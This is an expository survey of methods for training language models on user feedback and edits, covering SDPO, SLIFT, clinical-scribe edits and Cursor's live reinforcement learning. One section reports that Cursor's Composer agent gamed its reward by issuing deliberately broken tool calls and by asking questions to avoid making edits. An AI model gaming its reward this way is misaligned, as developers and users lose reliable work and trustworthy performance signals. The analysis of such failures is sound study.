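Kleine Buening and colleagues connect SDPO to the usual aim of maximising a user's hidden reward. They assume that the user chooses a reply with probability

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y),

where r(x, y, o) is the reward from the answer and reply together. They also assume that the model responds to the reply by Bayes' rule, so that π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) p(o | x, y). Dividing by π(y | x), taking logarithms and averaging over replies gives

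average log-ratio of the answer = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y).

On this basis, they interpret SDPO as implicitly maximising the reward. They call the assumptions idealised, but a further problem is that Z depends on the answer y, so unlike Z(x) in DPO, it doesn't cancel when we compare two answers. If one answer is better than another by the same amount whatever the user replies, r and log Z rise together and the log-ratio doesn't change.

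Bayes' rule can also make an answer more probable when users dislike it. Suppose the model writes "YES" and "YES, water is wet" equally often, and that 1% of users complain about the first and 80% about the second. Given only a complaint, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the model wrote the long answer from 50% to 99%. SDPO lowers the long answer's probability because the prompt presents the complaint as guidance, and the model follows it as an instruction. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the derivation is.

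### Training on real conversations

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations in which users showed signs of giving feedback. About 14,000 had a follow-up message, and these supplied around 50,000 triples. The scores before and after training were:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B, after SFT | Olmo3-7B, after DPO |
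|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

On AlpacaEval, a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. IFEval checks whether answers obey instructions that a program can verify. The hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

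The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got worse at hard prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on every benchmark. Most of the gains for Olmo were under one point and are hard to tell from noise without error ranges.

These results are somewhat surprising because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged answers. The users were complaining about other models' mistakes, and SDPO had to score text that Qwen or Olmo might never have written. The loss on such text only approximates the loss on the trained model's own answers.

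Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen at random from WildChat. Its AlpacaEval score still rose to 50.7, but its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Selecting conversations with feedback therefore helps, though the method can still work when much of the text is irrelevant.

The paper compares SDPO with only one other training method, SFT on the logged answers, which cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. This shows that SDPO doesn't work by imitating the log, but SFT was bound to do badly because the logged answers came from older models and had often annoyed users. The experiment doesn't show how SDPO compares with DPO on rewritten answers.

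### Adapting to one person

The same update can personalise a model while someone uses it. In one test, Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual text for beginners and commented briefly on each summary. The judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 comments (about three updates of 16 comments each), and more than 95% of the time after 200. The trained model did as well as one with the user's preferences written in its prompt, and sometimes better.

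When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted to the new one. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and retained the earlier ones. One user disliked emojis, and another disliked filler such as "Good question."

The same language model played the user and the judge, with the same description of the user's taste in its prompt. The judge was also told to ignore factual correctness, so an inaccurate summary could win. The simulated user always gave on-topic feedback. In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, methods that worked with GPT-4o as the user failed with people, which is a reason to expect slower progress outside the simulation.

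### Which parts of a reply should change the default?

Suppose the user had asked for a one-sentence email to Priya, gotten the stiff two-sentence draft, and replied: "That's two sentences. Say it's at noon. And can you write one to Tom?" SDPO puts the whole reply in the hindsight prompt, even though only its first sentence is about something the user had originally asked for.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each reply into separate points and sort them before training. Their method, SLIFT, uses the original model for the sorting, which depends on the set of answers that would fully satisfy the original request:

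- A Fix is something every such answer must have, like the single sentence.
- A Spec is something that some of them have and others lack, like the time of the meeting.
- A Null gives no usable guidance for this request. The email to Tom is a separate job, and vague or contradictory remarks also go here.

Qwen3-8B classified only 19% of the points in a set of real conversations as Fixes, while it classified 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls.

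SLIFT trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the frozen original model. The first, the Generalist, learns from Fixes alone. Write p_G for its probabilities at some position in the logged answer, p_H for the original model's with the Fixes in its prompt, and p_B for the original model's without them. The Generalist minimises the average over positions of

KL(p_G || p_H) + 0.5 KL(p_G || p_B).

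Both terms here are reverse KL divergences. The first pulls the model toward its behaviour in hindsight, and the second penalises it for leaving its original behaviour. As with the double penalty of He and colleagues, the optimum is a weighted geometric mean, here proportional to p_H^(2/3) p_B^(1/3). In the example about water, the optimal model would write the comma with probability 0.16, compared with 0.05 in hindsight and 0.70 originally. Both targets come from the frozen model, so they stay fixed during training.

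Li and colleagues score the model's original answers instead of having the model rewrite them and training on the rewrites. They chose this because a model correcting one fact may also change the order, style or level of detail, and SFT would reinforce those incidental changes as if the user had wanted them. Scoring the original also removes the need to generate a new answer.

The second adapter, the Specialist, handles optional refinements. It receives the request and the Generalist's answer, and outputs either KEEP or APPLY with a short note on what to change. After APPLY, the Generalist revises its answer once. When Li and colleagues build training examples from Specs, they keep a refinement only if something in the request or the answer makes it relevant. Only the user's reply mentions the time of the budget review, so this filter should exclude it, and the Specialist should not learn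 to invent meeting times.

### SLIFT's results, and a conflict over SDPO

Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 interactions from WildFB, another selection from WildChat. For SFT and DPO, the model rewrote the logged answers using the feedback. With Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro | Wins over logged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.55 | 44.51 | 62.32 | 77.36% |
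| SFT on rewrites | 81.81 | 43.37 | 61.68 | 76.88% |
| DPO on rewrites | 82.03 | 43.84 | 61.92 | 77.13% |
| SDPO | 79.82 | 41.76 | 60.47 | 75.68% |
| Generalist alone | 84.40 | 47.02 | 62.15 | 77.46% |
| SLIFT | 86.44 | 47.68 | 62.15 | 78.76% |

SDPO made both the model and a second one, Ministral 3 14B, worse on every measure. Kleine Buening and colleagues had reported gains for Qwen3-8B on the first three of these tests. The two teams used different selections of conversations and amounts of data, and Li and colleagues trained SDPO through an adapter at a tenth of the learning rate they used for SLIFT. Each team also had more reason to tune its own method than the other's. Until someone else repeats the comparison, it isn't clear that SDPO reliably helps on real conversations.

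The evidence for separating Fixes from Specs is also mixed. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen's Generalist on both, its AlpacaEval score fell from 47.02 to 44.63, almost back to the untrained level. With Ministral, the score rose slightly, from 64.27 to 64.61.

Part of SLIFT's advantage comes from revising answers after writing them, which the other trained models don't do. With Ministral, the Generalist added only about 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, and the Specialist added 2.1 by changing 12% of the answers. The Specialist also has to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. When its training data had no KEEP examples, Ministral's IFEval score dropped from 69.71 to 57.63.

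SLIFT produced larger gains with simulated users than with real ones. On MemoryBench, a test in which a language model supplies the feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen's average score from 49.17 to 55.85. A judge model rated 97% of MemoryBench's simulated feedback as relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, but only 50% of the real feedback in WildFB.

### How noisy is real chat feedback?

Liu and colleagues had already found that real replies help only sometimes. They collected answers that users had complained about and asked GPT-4o-mini to write new ones, either from the original request alone or with the complaint as well. They then ran SFT on 20,000 conversations with each kind of answer. The WildChat results were:

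| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.74 | 56.16 |
| Requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint helped on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but hurt on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is harmful when the request already says everything the user wants. SLIFT is meant to prevent the same problem by keeping Specs out of the default. But Liu and colleagues used SFT on a stronger model's full answers, so their experiment doesn't directly test SDPO or SLIFT.

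Praise can mislead in a different way. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they looked at, users were often praising the model for answering something it should have refused. SDPO would tend to reinforce such answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation, and suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt.

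Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the judges underrate the feedback. They removed the feedback that reflected only one person's taste, which was about half of it, then had models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without. Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% with feedback and 26% without.

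They then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model judge which revision was better without seeing the feedback. It chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. Liu and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. A reward model rated GPT-4o-mini's answer written with the complaint above the one written without it 48% of the time when the complaint was included in the reward model's input, and 19% when it wasn't.

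A language model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It agreed much more closely, at 0.81, on answers with planted errors. On those answers, feedback raised the share that were fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen. So a reply helps a model fix the answer it refers to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train on the replies, so their results don't show that the next user gets a better answer.

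### Feedback that follows the answer's own steps

If the hindsight prompt determines what SDPO teaches, its wording should matter. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, which a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved in numbered steps. In one condition, the hindsight prompt contained a correct reference solution. In another, it contained a critique in which a 32-billion-parameter model repeated the correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong one and continued from there.

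| | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Self-distillation, step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The token log-ratios suggest why. With a reference solution, they were negative almost everywhere, even when the model's own solution was correct, because the reference used different notation and phrasing. With a critique, they were large and negative only around the error. The critique's wording also affected them. When the critic wrote that a step was correct without repeating it, the log-ratios on that step became negative. When the critic quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the model tended to copy the quotation, and the log-ratios rewarded the mistake.

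However, the evidence is weak. The test set had only 30 problems, so the 13-point gap in the last column amounts to four problems. Kara and Ersoy picked each method's best checkpoint on the same problems, and they used forward KL instead of reverse KL. The critic worked from the reference solution, whereas a chat user rarely comments on an answer step by step.

Researchers training multi-turn agents have also begun to reshape feedback before using it. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes a method that condenses what happened later in a task into a comment on each turn. The method matches or beats GRPO with an eighth as many trial runs.

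A light edit repeats the words the user kept and replaces the others without quoting them, which is the form that worked best for Kara and Ersoy. A developer could put the edited email in the hindsight prompt and score the original draft against it, which should penalise "I hope you are well" but not the news about Thursday. A heavy rewrite would probably act more like a reference solution and penalise good wording along with bad. None of these experiments tested either kind of edit, so we don't yet know how SDPO would perform with edits in place of replies.

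## What goes wrong when real users' edits become training data?

A user who adds "at noon" to the email to Priya knows something the model didn't. Edits like this are common in real use. Jeong and colleagues studied 30,000 medical encounters from 2023 to 2026 in which an AI scribe drafted the patient's assessment and plan, and a clinician edited the draft. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit, meaning a change to the clinical content that the model's input doesn't support. For example, the clinician may have seen a new lab result or spoken to a colleague.

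The estimate is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing an ungrounded edit, and one of the researchers checked 20 notes and found that 80% of the flags were correct. Multiplying the two figures gives 45.6%. With only 20 notes checked, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The real figure could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out any ungrounded edits the model missed.

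### How these edits teach a model to invent things

SFT trains the model to write the edited text from the original context alone. Suppose a log contains many requests like the one about the budget review, none of which gives a time. Users add "at ten" to 40% of the emails, "at noon" to 35% and "at two" to 25%. With enough data, the ideal SFT model copies these proportions. It puts a time in every email, but the time is correct in only 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of them. More edits wouldn't help, because the model has already learned the proportions and the context doesn't include the correct time.

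DPO has a similar problem, because in every pair in this log, the preferred email gives a time and the other doesn't. The cost learner has it too. If the draft gives no time, the user has to insert two words, but if the draft says "at ten", the user only has to replace "ten" with "noon". So a wrong guess has a lower edit distance than leaving the time out, even when the user catches every mistake.

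The clinician's addition may be both true and important, so the edit looks fine in the log. It is a bad training target only because the model lacks the information the clinician had. Developers can still learn from such edits. If clinicians keep adding lab results, for instance, the scribe probably needs access to lab results.

### Sorting the edits

Jeong and colleagues classify each atomic edit (the smallest change that comes from a single intention) along three lines:

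| Distinction | Example of the former | Example of the latter |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | a paragraph becomes a bulleted list |
| Grounded or ungrounded | adding a diagnosis that the draft missed but earlier notes mention | adding a lab result that no note contains |
| Global or personal | correcting a diagnosis | writing "s/p" for "status post" |

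Clinical edits correct a fact, add something missing, cut something unnecessary, make a detail more specific, or change how certain a statement sounds. Formatting edits add no medical information, so only clinical edits can be grounded or ungrounded.

Edits that leave the medical content unchanged can still have a large edit distance. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often reorganise drafts, for example by moving a patient's surgical history into its own section. Edit distance counts a moved sentence as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. A word-level method such as SALT would penalise the sentence in its old position and reward it in the new one, even though its medical content is the same.

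### What raw edits did to three models

Real clinicians' edits to AI drafts aren't publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly synthetic dataset from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They had three open models summarise each of 5,821 hospital stays from the notes written before discharge. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for that patient, first in clinical content and then in style. Every detail it added therefore came from a clinician, including details that appear nowhere in the earlier notes.

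Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable. But these edits were much heavier than most of the real ones described so far. Qwen's drafts grew from 107 words to 305 on average, whereas the physicians whose edits trained SALT changed about 6% of tokens. The experiment may exaggerate the harm that ordinary edits would do. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians had, which would make some details they included look ungrounded when they weren't.

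Jeong and colleagues ran SFT on the edited summaries and evaluated the results with MEDCON and an accuracy rating. MEDCON compares the medical terms in a model's summary with those in the clinician's. The accuracy rating, from 1 to 5, measures how faithful the summary is to the patient's earlier notes.

| | MEDCON, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
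| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

All three models covered more of what clinicians write about but became less accurate. A developer who compared the models' summaries only with those written by clinicians would have thought the training had worked.

The same thing happened when Jeong and colleagues trained the models directly on the clinicians' summaries, with no draft involved. So any text by someone who knows more than the model, whether or not it is an edit, can teach the model to make things up.

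### Undoing the edits the model could not have made

To fix this, they filter the edits before training. GPT-5.5 compares each draft with its edited version, lists the atomic edits and checks each clinical one against the patient's notes. It then reverts those the notes don't support by removing additions, restoring deletions and putting back replaced wording, and keeps the rest. A final pass repairs broken sentences, though leaving it out made little difference to the results.

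To see how much the ungrounded edits mattered, Jeong and colleagues also trained Qwen with only some of them reverted:

| Ungrounded edits reverted | MEDCON | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.39 |
| None | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| 30% | 0.382 | 78.3% | 2.21 |
| 50% | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.40 |
| 75% | 0.376 | 82.8% | 2.72 |
| All | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 |

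After training with every flagged edit reverted, Qwen kept 93% of its gain on MEDCON and almost all of its original accuracy. Its summaries were still twice as long as before training (220 words versus 109), which left more room for error. Gemma's accuracy rose from 2.32 before training to 3.16 after filtered training.

The steady MEDCON scores are a little less impressive than they look, because Jeong and colleagues had removed unsupported claims from the clinicians' summaries in this test. A model could therefore gain little by guessing such claims.

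Even an imperfect filter helps, as they infer from the gradual rise in accuracy, but one that misses a quarter of the ungrounded edits leaves a lot of the damage in place. Reverting half of the ungrounded edits recovered only a third of the accuracy that reverting all of them did, and the last quarter of the edits accounted for more than 40% of the recovery.

Nurse practitioners also compared the trained models' summaries with the untrained models' for ten admissions, judging only which was better supported by the notes. Three of them rated each pair:

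| Training data | Better than untrained | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits reverted | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits reverted | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The verdict on raw edits agrees with the automatic scores. Ten admissions are too few to say which filter is better.

Reverting personal edits as well made Qwen's and Llama's summaries more faithful to the notes but reduced their gain in agreement with clinicians. Jeong and colleagues conclude that some edits tagged "personal" were useful to learn from.

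### How well can a model sort edits?

Many of those tags may be wrong. When three experts classified 25 edits as global or personal, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority on 13, or 52%. The sample was almost evenly split between the two tags, so random guessing would have done about as well. The experts found it hard too, and all three gave the same answer for only 16 of the 25.

GPT-5.5 did better on the other distinctions. It agreed with the experts on whether a change was clinical for 18 of 24 edits, and with clinicians' earlier annotations on whether a change was grounded for 75% to 80% of edits.

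Qwen's accuracy after training also depended on which model tagged and filtered the edits. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with GPT-5.5 about ungrounded edits in about 82% of cases. Qwen's accuracy was 2.85 with Claude's filtering, compared with 3.32 with GPT-5.5's and 1.94 with raw edits. The edits may have been easier for GPT-5.5 to sort because it had also written them. A filter for real clinicians' edits wouldn't have that advantage.

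Developers of coding tools have also found that the choice of edits matters. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes how GitHub trained a model to predict a programmer's next change. GitHub first used pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model too often suggested nothing, partly because finished changes don't show the steps that led to them. GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited, and found that a smaller set of good edits produced better models than a larger, less carefully chosen one, though it gives no figures for this comparison.

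GitHub also found that programmers' preferences differ. Some complained that the model suggested changes too eagerly, while others wanted it to suggest them more often. Averaging their feedback gives a default that suits neither group very well, and GitHub is looking into adapting the model to each programmer.

### The errors nobody edits

This kind of filter checks only the user's changes, so any error the user leaves in the draft stays in the training target.

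Simulated and real cases both suggest that this will happen. Biro and colleagues had physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, but according to epocrates, 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

Review worked better in an emergency department. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false details, but the least experienced one left them in. The audit also found six omissions. But when the physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the item missing from the draft in 21 of 36 cases, so an omission in an unedited draft isn't always a mistake.

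An empty edit is only weak evidence that a draft was good, but SFT treats the unedited draft as a perfect demonstration. Suppose that one draft in five contains an error, and that physicians send 40% of the faulty drafts and 60% of the good ones unchanged. Unedited drafts then make up 56% of all drafts, with 8% faulty and 48% good. About 14% of the unedited drafts are therefore faulty, compared with 20% of drafts overall.

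The value of an unedited draft as training data also depends on who left it alone. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using AI scribes. Of those 141, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. When someone from the first group changes nothing, the draft was probably fine. A developer could give more weight to unedited drafts from that group, or leave out those from people who rarely edit.

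Training on edits may also leave mostly the errors that users miss. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an obvious error that users always fix, and another 5% contain a subtle one that they always miss. If training cuts the obvious errors to 1% and doesn't affect the subtle ones, the total falls from 15% to 6%, but the share of errors that users miss rises from a third to five sixths. Users who rarely find a mistake may also start to check less carefully.

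### Training on accepted code suggestions

Programmers give a lot of this kind of feedback. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next change. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains it on the responses.

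Unwanted suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

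The expected reward is 0.15 at p = 0.4, so showing the suggestion is better than staying silent, but it falls to −0.15 at p = 0.1, where silence is better. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. A 50% threshold, for example, would use rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

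Training uses a policy gradient, as SDPO does, but with this reward in place of the log-ratio. The method needs suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next update. This took one and a half to two hours when Jackson and colleagues described it.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers were interrupted less often.

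That is a real improvement, but it shows why an acceptance rate is hard to interpret alone. A model can raise its rate by dropping the suggestions it is least sure of, without getting better at predicting code. GitHub reported a similar pattern for a November release of its model, which made 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. That works out to about 4% fewer accepted suggestions.

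Acceptance also reflects only the user's first judgment of a suggestion. Someone may accept a suggestion, notice a bug a minute later and rewrite the code, but the reward described for Tab would still count the suggestion as a success.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, handles larger jobs, such as fixing a bug across several files. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version to catch anything that has got worse, and releases it if the results are good.

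In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often with this training, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The gains are small, and the post gives no margins of error. But they were measured with real users doing their own work, unlike the results of almost all the experiments with simulated users.

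Composer also learned two ways to score well without helping. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so a valid call could earn a negative reward but a broken one could not. Training lowered the probability of valid calls that failed, and because probabilities must sum to one, broken calls became more likely. Composer therefore learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

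In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the code it wrote, so asking a question carried no risk of a penalty for bad code. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Tab can also avoid a penalty by staying silent, but Cursor controls how often it does so through the threshold in Tab's reward. Nothing in Composer's reward would have stopped the decline. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

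Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch, because users with real work to do won't tolerate them. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

That condition is the weak point. Users notice when an agent stops writing code, but they are less likely to notice a rare security flaw, and code with an unnoticed flaw stays in the codebase just as good code does. So live feedback does little about mistakes users can't see, even though it protects against tricks that annoy them.

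### What a reverse-KL penalty can and cannot do

Neither of Cursor's posts on live training mentions a KL penalty, but the posts are short, so Cursor may still use one. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later version of the agent, describes a KL penalty for reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments.

The report also explains how Cursor estimates the KL divergence between two models. Cursor samples tokens from one model and averages −log r over them, where r is the other model's probability for the token divided by the first model's. Many open-source programs use (r − 1) − log r instead. The two formulas have the same average, because r − 1 averages to zero, and the longer one varies less when the models are similar. But if the first model produces a token to which it gave a probability of 0.001, and the other model gives it 0.5, then r is 500, the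 simple formula gives −6.2 and the longer one gives 493. Cursor uses the simple formula because a few tokens like this can dominate the longer formula's estimate when the models differ a lot.

A reverse KL penalty could have slowed the spread of Composer's tricks. Suppose the reference model issues a broken command on 1% of hard tasks, and that doing so earns one more unit of reward than attempting the task. With β = 1, the closed-form solution multiplies the odds of a broken command by e, which raises its probability to 2.7%. With β = 0.2, the odds are multiplied by e⁵ and the probability rises to 60%. The larger β would have kept the trick rare and given Cursor's staff more time to find it.

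But the penalty would have limited a useful habit just as much. If the reference model checks its work on 1% of hard tasks, and checking also earns one more unit of reward, β = 1 limits checking to 2.7% of those tasks too. The penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities, so good and bad behaviours with the same probability and the same reward are treated identically. Fixing the reward distinguishes between them. When Cursor counted broken commands as failures, it removed the incentive for the trick without affecting any other behaviour.

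The same limit applies to the clinical edits. A reverse-KL penalty during SFT would keep the model closer to the original, which should reduce invented lab results. But it would also discourage the model from adding supported diagnoses that the original left out. Jeong and colleagues didn't try a penalty, so this trade-off hasn't been measured. Their filter is more selective than a penalty because it checks each change against the patient's notes.

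The reference model's probabilities can't filter out ungrounded edits on their own. An ungrounded addition like "at noon" is very unlikely under the reference model, but so is a rare diagnosis that the draft missed and the notes clearly state. A low probability means only that the text is surprising, so a filter also has to check whether the context supports it.

The reverse KL penalty can make errors that users miss harder to train away, because the reference model wrote those errors and they are therefore probable under it. If a later batch of edits comes from more careful users, a large β slows the model's response to their corrections.

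The KL penalty is good at limiting how far the model can move before someone checks it, which is useful when the reward is new or noisy. In live training, the penalty has to measure distance from a fixed model, because a five-hour cycle allows up to 33 updates a week and small changes would otherwise add up. Testing each version before release partly serves the same purpose, and it can catch a harmful change that is small in KL terms if someone thought to test for it.

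### Whose edits, and with whose permission?

Companies that want to train on edits must also decide whether to ask users' permission first. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April 2026 it would train on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. The data include what users type, what Copilot suggests and the surrounding code. The first item on GitHub's list of what it may collect is "Outputs accepted or modified by you", the record needed to train on edits. GitHub says training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several programming languages.

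The policy exempts business and enterprise customers. It also excludes code stored in private repositories, but it covers the snippets that Copilot processes while someone is working in one. In the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis, and users have a right to object. Opting out stops future collection but doesn't undo any training already done on a user's edits.

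Other companies have different rules. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor doesn't train on customers' data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on. When it's off, Cursor may store and train on prompts, code and editing actions. Zed, another code editor, collects training data for its edit-prediction model only if the user opts in, the project is open source and the user hasn't excluded the file. Zed's rule comes closest to Gao and colleagues' advice to ask first. A working product still seems possible under that rule, since Zed trained its Zeta2.1 model entirely on opt-in data.

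These rules also shape what a model learns. GitHub's new data exclude programmers whose employers pay for Copilot, and Zed's exclude all closed-source work. If those people write or edit code differently, more edits from everyone else won't teach the model their preferences.

The user's permission also doesn't cover other people who appear in the data. Priya never agreed to have emails about her meetings in a training set, and patients appear in their doctors' corrections. Ungrounded edits are especially worrying because they contain information that the user brought from outside, such as a name or a phone number, which a model trained on them might later repeat. Removing these edits should reduce this risk as well as the model's tendency to invent facts, although the original request can just as easily contain personal details.

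Privacy also limits what outsiders can check. Jeong and colleagues could study the 30,000 real encounters because they had positions at Abridge, which makes AI scribes. The records are proprietary even with patients' identities removed, so other researchers can't repeat the 45% estimate and can only work with the simulated edits.
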